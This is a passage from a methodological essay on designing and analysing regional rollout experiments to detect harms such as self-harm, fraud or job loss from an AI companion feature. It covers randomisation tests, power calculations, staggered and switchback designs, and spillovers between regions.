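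Step 2 assumes no effect in any region, which is stricter than assuming no effect on average. As Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Inference with few treated units*, the test can therefore reject too often when the effect varies across regions but averages zero. If the feature raised self-harm in some regions and lowered it in others, a small p-value would be evidence only that it had an effect in at least one region.

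Alvarez and colleagues also discuss what to do about an unlucky draw. Suppose the company randomly picks four of eight regions to treat, and the two largest are both picked. The test is still valid on average over all possible draws, but perhaps not over draws as lopsided as this one. One option is to compare the result only with allocations that treat both large regions. There are 15 of these, including the actual one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or 0.067, and the result cannot be significant at the 5% level. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to do this. Alvarez and colleagues lean towards it when the imbalance is likely to distort the result.

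### Why the test must follow the design

Comparing the result with all 70 allocations, including those the company ruled out, lowers the smallest possible p-value but can be misleading. Suppose the company used the single best split, with regions 980, 560, 430 and 240 on one side and the other four on the other, and tossed a coin to decide which side got the feature. One firm runs the hospitals in the first four regions and starts recording self-harm more thoroughly, so recorded emergencies grow faster in all four. Whichever side gets the feature, the real allocation is then one of the two most extreme of the 70, and the p-value is 0.029. The feature will look significantly harmful if the first four regions get it and significantly protective if the other four do. The p-value is 1 if the analyst uses only the two allocations that could have happened.

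The mistake can also hide an effect. In a matched-pairs study analysed by total emergencies, most of the 70 allocations are far more unbalanced than any the design allowed, so a real rise in emergencies would look small by comparison.

In the supergeo design of Chen and colleagues, the analyst must flip the treatment assignments of whole supergeos, never of the regions inside them. Under constrained randomisation, the analyst must use only the allocations that passed the balance check. The smallest possible p-value is 0.11 with the 18 allocations that passed the cutoff of 200 emergencies, and 0.25 with the eight that passed the cutoff of 60.

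*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) describes a related problem in trials that assign each cluster a percentage of people to treat and then pick those people at random. Suppose researchers want to test whether untreated people fare differently when 60% of their neighbours are treated rather than 20%. If they redraw the whole assignment, some untreated people become treated, and the hypothesis doesn't specify what their outcomes would have been. Liu and colleagues instead keep a fixed set of untreated people and reshuffle only the percentages between clusters.

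### Why cluster-robust standard errors fail

Most economists would instead start with the cluster-robust standard error, which standard software calculates automatically. It treats the regions, rather than the coin tosses that assign them, as the source of chance. Alvarez and colleagues note that since the 1940s economists have treated such data as one of many ways events could have turned out, even when the regions make up a whole country.

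For a simple comparison of k₁ treated and k₀ control regions, the estimated variance is

Σ r²/k₁² (over treated regions) + Σ r²/k₀² (over control regions),

where r is the distance between a region's change and the average change in its own group. The formula allows any pattern of correlation among people in the same region. It works well with many regions in both groups. With one treated region, that region is its own average, so r is exactly zero and the formula adds nothing for the noisiest part of the comparison. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

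Alvarez and colleagues simulated studies with 100 control regions, well-behaved noise and no effect. A test at the 5% level raised a false alarm 84% of the time with one treated region, 35% with two, 22% with three and 15% with five. In other simulations, *From Coverage to Consequences* (2025), a study of Medicaid cuts, also finds false alarm rates above 59% with one treated state, and *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) finds about 30% with four groups in total.

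The problem is milder with four treated and four control regions, provided they are equally noisy. If the noise is normally distributed, the formula above with the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors gives false alarms 14% of the time. Common software enlarges the variance slightly and uses a stricter cutoff from the t-distribution, which lowers the rate to about 7%.

Significance tests with few regions are even less reliable when the regions differ in size. MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations in which one cluster held half the observations. The false alarm rate rose as the researchers added more small clusters, and approached 50% with 201 clusters. Real data can be this unbalanced, since about half of all American companies are incorporated in Delaware. MacKinnon and colleagues reject the rule of thumb that 42 or 50 clusters are enough. They argue that 20 can be enough in very favourable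 cases, while 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones.

The jackknife gives a better standard error by leaving out one region at a time and measuring how much the estimate changes. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) finds it very robust to differences in cluster size, but it helps less when few regions are treated. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) simulated 40 states in which a policy arrives in waves. With one treated state per wave, the jackknife produced false positives about 17% of the time. With ten per wave, the rate was below 6%, but it rose again to 13% when only two states remained untreated. The false-positive rate for randomisation tests stayed between 4.4% and 5.3% throughout.

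Companies also often launch in waves. Newer versions of difference-in-differences avoid comparing a newly treated region with one that already has the product, but they don't prevent false alarms when there are few regions. Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife*, find that with few clusters, false alarms are at least as common in the popular Callaway–Sant'Anna version as in the traditional method. The jackknife helped greatly, but not in every setting with few treated clusters.

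### Methods made for few regions

The simplest remedy is to reduce each region or pair to one number and run an ordinary t-test. The four pair differences of 5, 3, 2 and −1 average 2.25, with a standard error of 1.25, so t is 1.8. With three degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.17 and the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 6.2 percentage points.

The t-test, unlike the randomisation test, can reach significance with four pairs. Differences of 3, 2, 2 and 2 would give a p-value of 0.003, against 0.125 from the randomisation test. The t-test gains this power by assuming that the noise is normally distributed, which nobody can check with four numbers. Researchers often justify the assumption by noting that each region's figure averages over many people. That argument covers random variation between individuals but not local events such as a hospital closure, which affect the whole region at once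 and don't average out. Alvarez and colleagues make the same objection, and describe versions of the t-test that allow treated regions to be noisier than control regions. Economists used one of these in an experiment on management in India with 11 treated and seven control units.

The wild cluster bootstrap uses simulated data in place of a textbook distribution. Researchers fit a model as if the feature had no effect and keep the residuals, the part of the data the model leaves unexplained. They then toss a coin for each region and, on tails, reverse the sign of all its residuals. Adding the residuals back to the model's predictions creates a fake dataset with no effect but realistic correlation within regions. Researchers calculate the t-statistic for each fake dataset and count how often it exceeds the t-statistic from the real data. Eight regions allow 2⁸, or 256, fake datasets. A variant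 that multiplies each region's residuals by one of six numbers allows about 1.7 million.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend this bootstrap for almost every study with clusters, but it is unreliable when very few clusters are treated. If emergencies surge in the only treated region, the no-effect model leaves a large residual there. That residual goes into every fake dataset, so the fake results are often as extreme as the real one, and the test almost never rejects the hypothesis of no effect. This is dangerous in a study of harm because a company could present the result as evidence of safety. MacKinnon and colleagues advise checking results with other methods when a study has 12 or fewer clusters, or six or fewer in either group. The eight-region study meets both conditions.

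Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber published a method in 2011 for studies with as few as one treated region. It estimates the noise in the treated region from the control regions. Researchers calculate how far each control region's change lies from the control average, and the p-value is the share of those distances at least as large as the estimated effect. Alvarez and colleagues show that a small modification makes the method identical to reshuffling the treatment among regions, so the number of regions similarly limits how small the p-value can be. With one treated region, a study needs about 20 control regions to reach the 5% level.

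The method assumes that treated and control regions are equally noisy. Small regions fluctuate more in percentage terms, so the method will produce too many false alarms if a small region such as region 240 is treated, and will miss real effects if a large one such as region 980 is. Bruno Ferman and Cristine Pinto correct for this by estimating how noise depends on size and rescaling the control regions' distances accordingly. In the simulations in *From Coverage to Consequences*, which had 16 or 38 control states, a correction of this type kept the false alarm rate at or below 5%. Seven control regions are probably too few to estimate the relationship between size and noise.

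Approximate permutation tests do not assume that all regions are equally noisy. Researchers estimate a separate effect for each treated region, for example by comparing it with one control region, and then reverse the signs of these estimates in every combination. The arithmetic is the same as for matched pairs, but the test assumes that the errors in the separate estimates are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. It does not require random assignment, so it can apply to a launch that nobody randomised. It goes wrong if the feature is known to affect some regions more than others, because those estimates are not centred on the average effect. Reaching significance at the 5% level takes at least six treated regions, and at the 10% level at least five.

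The result also depends on which control region is paired with which treated region. Four treated and four control regions can be paired in 24 ways, and an analyst who tried them all could report the p-value that suited them best. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) proposes a rule that uses the data to choose the grouping. In simulations that combined 11 clusters into five groups, the rule controlled the false positive rate and detected real effects more often than a random grouping did. Alvarez and colleagues instead combine the p-values from many groupings into one.

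They suggest that researchers report the p-value from every method they find plausible. If at least one of the methods is valid, rejecting the null hypothesis only when the largest p-value is below 5% keeps the false alarm rate below 5%. But with eight regions, the largest p-value will often come from a method that can't reject at all.

### Comparing months instead of regions

A study with eight regions may still have many months of records. Time-based methods compare the months after the launch with the months before it, which avoids the problem of having few regions.

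The traditional test for synthetic controls is a placebo test. Researchers pretend that each untreated region was the treated one, build a synthetic control for it, and check whether the real effect stands out from the pretend ones. With one treated region out of eight, the p-value can't go below 1/8. Lihua Lei and Timothy Sudijono's *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2025) gets below such limits by leaving out two regions at a time instead of one. Abadie and Zhao describe this refinement as particularly effective when few rearrangements are available. But its basic guarantee against false alarms assumes that every region was equally likely to get the treatment. Abadie and Zhao's own design picks the treated regions deliberately, so they rule out tests that reassign treatment among regions. Their test reshuffles time periods instead.

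Suppose the company has five years of monthly records. It uses the first 48 months to choose the weights and sets aside the last 12 as what Abadie and Zhao call blank periods. The assistant then launches, and the study runs for 12 months. Researchers calculate the gap between the weighted treated and control averages in each of the 24 blank and study months. Their test statistic is the average absolute gap over the 12 study months. They calculate the same average for each of the roughly 2.7 million ways of picking 12 months from the 24. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as large as the one for the study months.

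The blank months have to stay out of the fitting because the weights partly match noise in the first 48 months, so almost any later month would look unusual compared with those months. In a method by Victor Chernozhukov, Kaspar Wüthrich and Yinchu Zhu, researchers instead fit the model to all the months, including the study months, on the assumption that the feature had no effect. Overfitting then shrinks every month's gap alike.

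In Abadie and Zhao's Walmart example, where there was no effect, the test gave a p-value of 0.933. In their simulation, which had only five blank periods, the test detected the effect in 67% of datasets when one unit was treated and 95% when up to seven were. The simulated effects were several times larger than the noise, whereas a 2% change in self-harm would probably be smaller than the noise.

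Abadie and Zhao also use the blank periods to build confidence intervals, a method called split conformal inference. For a 95% interval, researchers find the size that 95% of the blank gaps do not exceed, then add it to and subtract it from the estimated effect in each study month. With 12 blank months, this is the largest blank gap. If that gap was 5%, every monthly estimate has a margin of 5 percentage points either way. Even if nothing changes at the launch, a new month has a 1 in 13 chance of having a larger gap than all 12 blank months, so the interval covers the true effect about 92% of the time rather than 95%. Abadie and Zhao prove that coverage approaches 95% as the numbers of fitting and blank periods grow.

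All these methods assume that the noise behaves the same way before and during the rollout. Abadie and Zhao's p-value is exact if the blank and study months are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of their shocks was equally likely. A national trend doesn't violate this, because it cancels out of the gap. Abadie and Zhao also show that the test is approximately valid without exchangeability when the fitting period is long. But that result assumes that local noise is independent from month to month, and local events often last longer than a month.

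Suppose a hospital in a treated region adopts a new recording system in the month of the launch, and this widens the gap in all 12 study months beyond anything in the blank months. A test comparing the study months with the blank months will give a p-value of 1 in 2.7 million, because it counts one event as 12 separate pieces of evidence. This is the same error as treating the residents of a region as independent. A randomisation test on the four matched pairs would still give a p-value of at least 0.125.

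Researchers can check for this problem before the launch. With ten years of monthly records, they could pretend that the feature had launched at the start of each of the last five years and run the whole procedure each time. If a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in two of those five years, local shocks clearly last too long for the test to be reliable. Five years without a false alarm would be weaker evidence that the test is reliable, because even a test with a 20% false alarm rate has about a one-in-three chance of giving none in five years.

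## How large a harm the design could detect

The tests in the previous section limit how often a harmless feature looks harmful. With eight regions, the more likely mistake is missing a real harm. Before the launch, researchers can calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the study would find statistically significant with a stated probability, usually 80%.

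### The Hayes and Bennett formula

Public-health researchers often plan such trials with a formula that Richard Hayes and Steve Bennett published in 1999. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the version for event rates:

c = 1 + (zₐ + zᵦ)² × [(r₁ + r₂)/y + k²(r₁² + r₂²)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

- c is the number of regions needed in each group.
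- r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates of harm without and with the feature.
- y is the number of person-years observed in each region, assumed equal.
- k is the coefficient of variation between clusters, meaning the standard deviation of the regions' true rates divided by their average.
- zₐ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and zᵦ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. The square of their sum is 7.85.

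The extra 1 at the start compensates for using the normal distribution with few regions. The first term in the square brackets is chance variation in individual cases, and the second is variation between regions.

If researchers compare raw rates, k is large. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Intentional self-harm (suicide) deaths* (2025) reports 2024 suicide rates from 7.6 per 100,000 in the Australian Capital Territory to 19.3 in the Northern Territory, and k is roughly 0.25 after subtracting chance variation. At that k, eight regions could detect only a change of about 60% or more. In a regional rollout, researchers would instead compare each region with its own past, so k becomes the typical gap between a region's rate and the rate its past records predict. The rest of this section calls that gap drift.

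### The calculation for eight regions

Suppose each of the eight regions has 275,000 people and 550 self-harm emergencies a year, so each group of four regions has 2,200 emergencies a year. Suppose also that the number of emergencies in each region drifts by 5% a year, independently of the others.

1. Chance variation in the counts gives the difference between the groups a relative variance of 2/2,200, or 0.00091. The standard error from chance alone is therefore 3.0%.
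2. Drift adds 2 × 0.05²/4, or 0.00125. The standard error rises to 4.6%.
3. A t-test on eight regions has six degrees of freedom. Significance requires an estimate 2.45 standard errors from zero, and an 80% chance of getting one requires a true effect about 0.91 standard errors larger still. The minimum detectable effect is 3.35 × 4.6%, or about 16%.

Four matched pairs leave only three degrees of freedom, so the multiplier becomes 4.16. If matching does not reduce the standard error, the minimum detectable effect becomes 19%. Pairing lowers the minimum detectable effect only if matching cuts the standard error by more than about a fifth.

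| Eight regions with | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% drift | 4.6% | 16% |
| 5% drift, in matched pairs that match no better than chance | 4.6% | 19% |
| 5% drift and ten times as many emergencies | 3.7% | 12% |
| 2.5% drift | 3.5% | 12% |
| No drift | 3.0% | 10% |

Under the formula, detecting a 2% rise would require about 170 regions of this size in each group, or 94 million people in all. Splitting the eight regions into smaller ones would provide more units but also cause more spillovers across borders. It would not reduce the 3.0% that comes from chance, so the minimum detectable effect would still be at least about 8%.

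Several approximations make these figures optimistic. The calculation treats the regions as equal in size, but the original eight had between 240 and 980 emergencies. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (Pankratev, 2026) shows that unequal sizes multiply the variance from regional shocks by 1 + cv², where cv is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. For the original regions the factor is 1.23, which raises the 16% to about 17%.

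The calculation also treats emergencies as independent of each other. The *National Self-Harm Registry Ireland Annual Report 2024* (Joyce, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that 147 people accounted for 12% of hospital visits for self-harm. On the Irish figures, repeat visits make the chance variation about one and a half times as large as the formula assumes. Researchers can avoid most of this extra variation by counting each person only once a year. The remaining assumptions are that drift follows a normal distribution and that past records predict each region's rate without any error of their own.

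### How much regions really drift

Official records can replace the invented 5%. SAVE (2025), an American suicide-prevention organisation, publishes yearly suicide counts by state, compiled from federal data. For the eight largest states between 2014 and 2023, the differences between each state's yearly change and the eight-state average have a standard deviation of 3.3%. Chance alone would produce 3.1%. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance leaves a drift of about 1% a year, though with so few years the true figure could be anything from zero to nearly 3%. In the Australian figures for the five largest states, the same standard deviation is 4.6%, less than the 6.5% expected from chance, so there is no sign of drift.

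Suicide counts are therefore steadier than assumed in the example, but suicides are rare. The eight largest American states had about 21,000 in 2023, more than two-fifths of the national total. If a company randomised all eight and compared one year with the year before, the minimum detectable effect would be 7% with a drift of 1%, and 9% with a drift of 2.5%. Late revisions can also be larger than the 2% rise the study is meant to detect. In Australia, coroners' later findings raised the 2022 count by 2.9%.

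Emergency visits for self-harm are more common but seem to drift more. In yearly figures from the National Suicide Research Foundation, which runs the Irish registry, the national rate typically moved by 4% a year between 2002 and 2023, mostly for reasons other than chance. Some of that movement would be common to every region of a country and cancel out, but neighbouring places can diverge. Visits in Northern Ireland fell by 12%, from 8,025 in the Public Health Agency's *Northern Ireland Self-harm Registry data, 2022/23* (2026) to 7,071 in its *Northern Ireland Self-harm Registry data, 2023/24* (2026). Northern Ireland's published rate per 100,000 people fell by 8%, while the rate in the Republic fell by 3% between 2022 and 2023. A drift of 5% looks a little pessimistic for emergency visits, but not unreasonable.

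Hospital admissions are worse than either. *Intentional self-harm hospitalisations by states and territories*, from Australia's health statistics agency (AIHW), reports that the rate in Victoria fell from 120 to 78 per 100,000 in a single year, possibly because emergency departments changed their admission policy. If Victoria had been one of four treated regions, that fall would have hidden a 9% rise across the group. English hospitals have been moving same-day emergency care from one dataset to another, and some began years before others. The Birmingham City Observatory's *Emergency admissions for self harm ICP outcomes framework resident locality* warns that the move may reduce recorded admissions. Researchers should calculate drift from the exact records they plan to use, including any years when the recording changed.

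### How this compares with plausible effects of AI

In the running example, the companion feature raises users' risk by 10%. With a 20-point adoption gap, that raises risk across the region by only 2%. Users' risk would have to rise by 80% for the regional rise to reach 16%.

Few things change self-harm that much in a year. The Irish rate rose by 19% between 2007 and 2010, during a severe recession. It fell by 10% between 2014 and 2024, while the country was carrying out a national strategy to reduce suicide. An eight-region study with 5% drift would probably miss a 10% change, even if it happened in one year.

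If the true effect is 2%, the study has about a 6.5% chance of a significant result. That chance would be 5% if the feature were harmless, so the test would barely distinguish the two cases.

The regions in the previous section were larger, with 4,000 emergencies each and a drift of 3%. Their standard error of 2.6% gives a minimum detectable effect of 9%. The design could therefore detect a disaster, such as a popular feature that raises its users' risk by half, but not the moderate harms people mostly argue about.

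### Getting more from the same eight regions

Whether a longer pre-period helps depends on how regions drift. If a region returns to its usual level after an odd year, a one-year baseline is unreliable because that year may have been odd. The minimum detectable effect is then 22% with one year of records and 17% with a five-year average. If changes last, as they do when a hospital adopts a new recording system, older records no longer reflect the region's current level. The minimum detectable effect is then 19% with one year and 21% with a five-year average.

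Subtracting the baseline can make the result noisier than ignoring it. In formulas that Rutterford and colleagues collect, subtraction multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ) when regions are large, where ρ is the correlation between a region's earlier and later rates, so it adds noise if ρ is below 0.5. Regression on the baseline multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², which is never worse than subtracting or ignoring the baseline, but with eight regions it uses up one of the six degrees of freedom. Long records can help with any harm that hospitals or schools already count, but not with a newly commissioned loneliness survey, which has no earlier data.

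Counting ten times as many emergencies would lower the minimum detectable effect only from 16% to 12%, because drift remains. Counting harm among the people most likely to use the feature helps more. Irish women aged 15 to 19 go to hospital for self-harm at 3.6 times the overall rate. If teenagers account for 15% of emergencies and the adoption gap among them is 50 percentage points, the expected effect rises from 2% to 5%. But with only 330 emergencies in each group, the minimum detectable effect also rises, to 29%. With ten times as many people in every region, it would be 14%. In both cases the expected effect is larger relative to the minimum than before, but still too small to detect reliably.

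Surveys measure common harms such as loneliness directly. The expected effect on these harms was 0.02 standard deviations, but the minimum detectable effect would be 0.034 even with 5,000 respondents in every region and no drift.

Researchers can combine several outcomes, such as emergency visits, crisis-line contacts and loneliness scores, into an index by putting them on a common scale and averaging them. If three outcomes each have a minimum detectable effect of 16% and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the minimum detectable effect for the index is 11%. An index suits a feature that damages mental health in general. If the feature affects only one of the three outcomes, averaging dilutes the effect by a factor of three but reduces the noise by just over a quarter, so the study becomes less sensitive. An index is useless for a specific harm such as fraud. Changes in the outcomes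 can also cancel out, for example if good advice sends more people to hospital while fewer feel lonely. Researchers also have to fix the weights before the launch.

Widening the adoption gap between treated and control regions from 20 to 60 percentage points triples the effect to 6% and cuts the number of regions needed in each group from 170 to 20. No other change to a simple comparison of these regions helps as much. A wide gap is easiest to achieve for a new model version or a safeguard, which reaches every user by default. A company could also advertise an optional feature heavily in the treated regions, though the extra users might differ from those who would normally adopt it. The company can do little to widen the gap for a $200-a-month plan, or where rival products already provide much the same thing. Even if everyone in the treated regions used the companion feature and nobody elsewhere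 did, a 10% rise in users' risk would raise the risk in those regions by only 10%, and the smallest rise that eight regions can detect is 16%.

### Switching regions on in waves

In a stepped-wedge design, every region starts without the feature and researchers randomise the order in which regions get it. Two of the eight might get it after ten weeks, two more after twenty, and so on until all eight have it. Medical researchers use the design fairly often. The US National Institutes of Health counts five stepped-wedge trials among 21 pragmatic trials in one of its programmes. The design would appeal to companies because they already stagger launches and every region eventually gets the feature.

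There are 2,520 ways to assign eight regions to four waves of two, but only 70 ways to choose four of the eight, so a randomisation test can produce much smaller p-values with waves. But the estimate may be less precise. The information from each period is proportional to the number of regions with the feature times the number without it. Over five periods, the waves give 0, 12, 16, 12 and 0, or 40 in total. Treating four regions throughout gives 16 in every period, or 80 in total. If past records establish each region's usual level, and the noise is independent from period to period, the waves double the variance and raise the minimum detectable effect from 16% to about 22%. Without past records, the waves do better than a parallel design that must use its first period to collect a baseline.

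A rollout in waves suits harms that appear within weeks and then continue. By the time a slow harm such as dependence develops, few or no control regions may be left.

### Alternating on and off

A company could also switch the feature on and off repeatedly in each region, in a random pattern. Technology companies call this a switchback experiment, and clinical researchers call a similar design a cluster cross-over trial. Each region serves as its own control, so any trait of the region that stays the same from week to week cancels out. Rutterford and colleagues recommend cross-over designs when few clusters are available.

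With weekly switching for a year, the eight regions provide 416 region-weeks, half of them with the feature. Yearly drift affects both halves about equally. If each region's weekly figure also fluctuates by 10% for local reasons that last only a week, the minimum detectable effect is about 9%, compared with 16% for the original design. Ten times as many emergencies would reduce it to about 4%, because drift is no longer the main source of error.

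Pankratev, who works at the delivery company DoorDash, simulated experiments of this kind with 200 regions that switched every hour for a day. The true effect was 1% of the average outcome. An unadjusted analysis detected it 13% of the time, and an analysis that also used machine-learning predictions of the outcome detected it 45% of the time. The adjusted analysis needed about three days of data to detect the effect 80% of the time, while the unadjusted one needed two weeks. With only ten regions, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect between 82% and 87% of the time.

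The design fails when the feature's effects continue after it is switched off. Harm from a week with the feature then carries over into the following "off" week, which shrinks the measured difference between the two. For a harm that takes months to develop, such as dependence or lost skills, the difference would be close to zero however serious the harm was. In Pankratev's simulations, severe carryover gave the estimates the wrong sign. The more precise analysis then found a significant effect with the wrong sign in 38% of runs, compared with 11% for the unadjusted analysis.

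Alternation would be especially misleading for a companion feature, because distress at losing the companion, like that of the Soulmate users, could raise self-harm in the "off" weeks. Alternation suits harms that follow within hours and then stop, such as poisonings after bad medical advice or crashes caused by drivers talking to a voice assistant. Researchers can let short effects fade by discarding the first day or two after each switch, which leaves less data to analyse.

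### Reading the result

A study this weak will usually find nothing significant, whether or not the feature is harmful. Suppose emergencies grow by 1% more in the treated regions, with a standard error of 4.6%. The 95% interval runs from about −10% to 12%. This excludes a rise of more than 12%, which with a 20-point adoption gap means a rise of more than about 60% in users' risk, but it doesn't exclude a rise of 2% or 10%. A company that reported only "no significant increase in self-harm" would hide the upper limit, which is the study's most useful result.

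In official statistics, "no significant change" can describe a rate that rose or fell by more than 10%. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) reports no significant change in 45 states, including Mississippi, where the suicide rate rose by 10.7%, and New Hampshire, where it fell by 12%.

A regulator that wants evidence of safety should set, before the launch, the largest rise it would tolerate, and then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. Rutterford and colleagues give formulas for such trials, which replace the expected effect with the tolerated rise and use a one-sided test. The study would need about 22 regions of 275,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of excluding a rise of more than 5% if the feature is harmless.

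Significant results from weak studies can also mislead, because they tend to exaggerate the effect. With a standard error of 4.6%, an estimate normally has to exceed 11% to be significant, although a smaller one can be significant if the regions happen to look unusually alike. If the true effect is 2%, the significant estimates will average nearly 10%, about five times the truth, and roughly 15% of them will have the wrong sign. A company that stopped a launch after such a result might be right to do so, but it should not tell the public that the feature raised self-harm by 10%. A second study in other regions would probably find a much smaller effect, which people could wrongly take as evidence that the harm had gone away.

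## Spillovers between regions

The calculations so far assume that switching on the companion feature in one region does not affect the other seven. If it does, the control regions no longer show what would have happened without the feature, and the study can give the wrong answer however many people live in each region.

Trials on individuals leave out the effects of other people's use. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) therefore recommends randomising whole groups, such as schools, and suggests using such trials for generative AI too. But effects can also spread from one group to another.

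### How effects cross borders

Commuters are the most obvious route for spillovers. The company can limit leaks of access through travel and VPNs by tying each account to a home region, but this doesn't stop the feature from affecting people who don't have it. Someone who lives in a control region and works in a treated one spends the day with colleagues who use the feature. If those colleagues have become withdrawn, the commuter may become lonelier too. The control region then has worse outcomes than it would have had without the rollout, so the study understates the harm.

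Friends and relatives often live beyond commuting distance. A student who confides in the companion may stop phoning a sister three regions away. Felton lists several ways in which social media could harm people who don't use it: friends show them posts, low mood spreads from one person to another, and they miss out when social life moves online. Similar effects of a companion feature would make control regions look worse. If the feature instead makes its users happier, their relatives elsewhere may benefit, which would make control regions look better. In both cases, the study would understate the feature's effect.

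AI-written content and scams can reach every region at once. A swindler in a treated region who writes better messages with the assistant can send them to all eight regions, so fraud also rises in the control regions and the study understates the harm. A feature that warns users about scams may also raise fraud in the control regions, if swindlers give up on the treated regions and concentrate there instead. The study would then exaggerate the feature's benefit, because fraud would fall in the treated regions and rise in the control regions.

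National labour markets can bias the estimated effect in either direction. Suppose firms in the treated regions use an AI agent to win customers from firms in the control regions, and employment rises by 1% in the treated regions and falls by 1% in the control regions. The study finds a gain of 2%, although the country has gained no jobs. But if the agent replaces bookkeepers who serve clients nationwide, the control regions lose jobs too, and the study understates the loss.

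News coverage could lower or raise self-harm in the control regions. A report about the companion harming a teenager might lead parents everywhere to monitor their children's use of rival apps more closely, which would reduce self-harm in the control regions and make the study overstate the harm. Detailed coverage of a suicide can also lead to imitation, which would increase self-harm in the control regions and make the study understate the harm.

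National institutions may change too. A national crisis line might cut its night shift because fewer people call from the treated regions, and callers in the control regions would then wait longer. Felton calls this institutional adaptation and points out that a trial could capture it only if a large part of the country changed its behaviour.

### The bias from uniform spillover

Suppose the eight regions are equal in size, each affects all the others equally, and the company switches the feature on in four of them. Switching it on in one region raises self-harm there by a. Switching it on in all seven other regions would raise self-harm in that region by b, so each of the seven contributes b/7.

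- Each treated region gets its own effect plus spillover from three others, a + 3b/7.
- Each control region gets spillover from four others, 4b/7.

The difference between the treated and control groups is a − b/7, where a is the effect of a region's own rollout and b is the total spillover it would receive if all seven other regions were treated. A full rollout would therefore have an effect of a + b in every region. If a is 2% and b is 3%, self-harm rises by 3.3% in the treated regions and 1.7% in the control regions. The measured difference is about 1.6%, although a full rollout would raise self-harm by 5%.

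Balancing the regions better can't fix this, because all 70 allocations give the same difference, a − b/7, as does treating one region or seven. Adding regions hardly helps. With 210 equal media markets, the difference would be a − b/209, or almost exactly 2%, which is still 3 percentage points too low.

Comparing regions cannot detect an effect that spreads evenly across the country. Suppose each treated region raises fraud by 0.5% in every region, including itself. Then a is 0.5% and b is 3.5%, so the study would find no difference between treated and untreated regions, even though a full rollout would raise fraud by 4%. Fraud would rise by 2% across the country during the study, but researchers comparing regions would mistake this for a national trend.

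The labour-market example uses the same formula with the sign of b reversed. With a at 1.75% and b at −1.75%, the measured gain is 2% and the full-rollout effect is zero.

### Assuming that effects stay within a region

Most analyses of cluster trials assume that such effects don't occur. According to *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, the statisticians Hudgens and Halloran defined the effects of a vaccine for a population divided into groups, where people can affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. This assumption, called partial interference, lets researchers split up the population-level effect, which vaccine researchers call the overall effect. In the original example, the overall effect was 1.4 emergencies per 10,000 people. The direct effect of using the feature was 2 per 10,000 and the indirect effect of other people's use was 1, so the total effect on a user was 3.

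A regional rollout can measure the overall effect if spillovers stay within regions (partial interference). Felton cites a 2026 trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani as suggestive evidence that getting whole groups off social media has a larger effect per person than getting individuals off it, but only about a third of the other members of each group complied.

The assumption of no spillovers between groups is hard to believe for whole regions of a country. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* states its strictest form, that people in different groups have no contact. Two villages a day's walk apart may come close to that, but two provinces that share a railway and television news do not. Statisticians have only recently begun to drop the assumption for cluster trials. *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (2026)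 identifies two main methodological papers on the subject, one of them by Michael Leung.

### Buffer zones

Field researchers often try to prevent spillovers by leaving space between the groups. *A cluster randomised controlled trial of the community effectiveness of two interventions* reports a trial in rural Malawi in which women in control villages were expected to hear the health messages from friends, relatives and travellers, which would dilute the difference between groups. The trial therefore randomised clusters of villages rather than single villages, and studied only the villages near the centre of each cluster.

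In what epidemiologists call a fried-egg design, everyone in a cluster gets the assigned treatment, but researchers measure outcomes only in the central "yolk" and use the surrounding "white" as a buffer. An Ethiopian trial of ways to control the eye disease trachoma, *Cluster randomised controlled trial of double-dose azithromycin mass drug administration*, used this design with 68 clusters. *Assessment of Vaccine Herd Protection* suggests it for crowded places such as urban slums, where researchers cannot isolate clusters from one another.

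Researchers could count emergencies only among people who live at least 50 km from a regional border. This would remove much of the spillover from commuting, but it would not reduce spillover from phone calls, scams or news.

The right buffer width depends on what crosses the border. *Reducing mosquito-borne disease transmission to humans* notes that *Aedes* mosquitoes tend to travel up to 500 metres from where they hatch, while *Anopheles* can cover 10 km a day. It also notes that wide buffers are hard to create without making the areas less alike. *Analysis of contamination in cluster randomized trials of malaria interventions* adds that where people get infected varies too. People usually catch malaria at or near home, because *Anopheles* bite at night, but they may catch dengue at school or work. By the same logic, it makes sense to assign an AI companion that people use in the evening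 by home address, and an agent that does office work by workplace.

Pollmann (2020), in *Causal Inference for Spatial Treatments*, explains why a more distant comparison group isn't always better. People far from a treated place are less likely to feel the treatment's effects, but they are also less likely to resemble the people who live there. If only city centres are treated, the distant comparison group lives in suburbs, and adding more cities to the study doesn't make suburban trends more like those in city centres.

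*Cluster-Randomized Trials with Cross-Cluster Interference* (Leung, 2023) raises two other objections to the fried-egg design. People in the middle of a cluster may differ from those near its edge, so the study estimates an effect for only part of the population. The design also discards data unnecessarily where the clusters on both sides of a border happen to have the same treatment. Leung instead keeps everyone whose surroundings within a chosen radius all have the same treatment status, and gives more weight to people who were unlikely to meet that condition.

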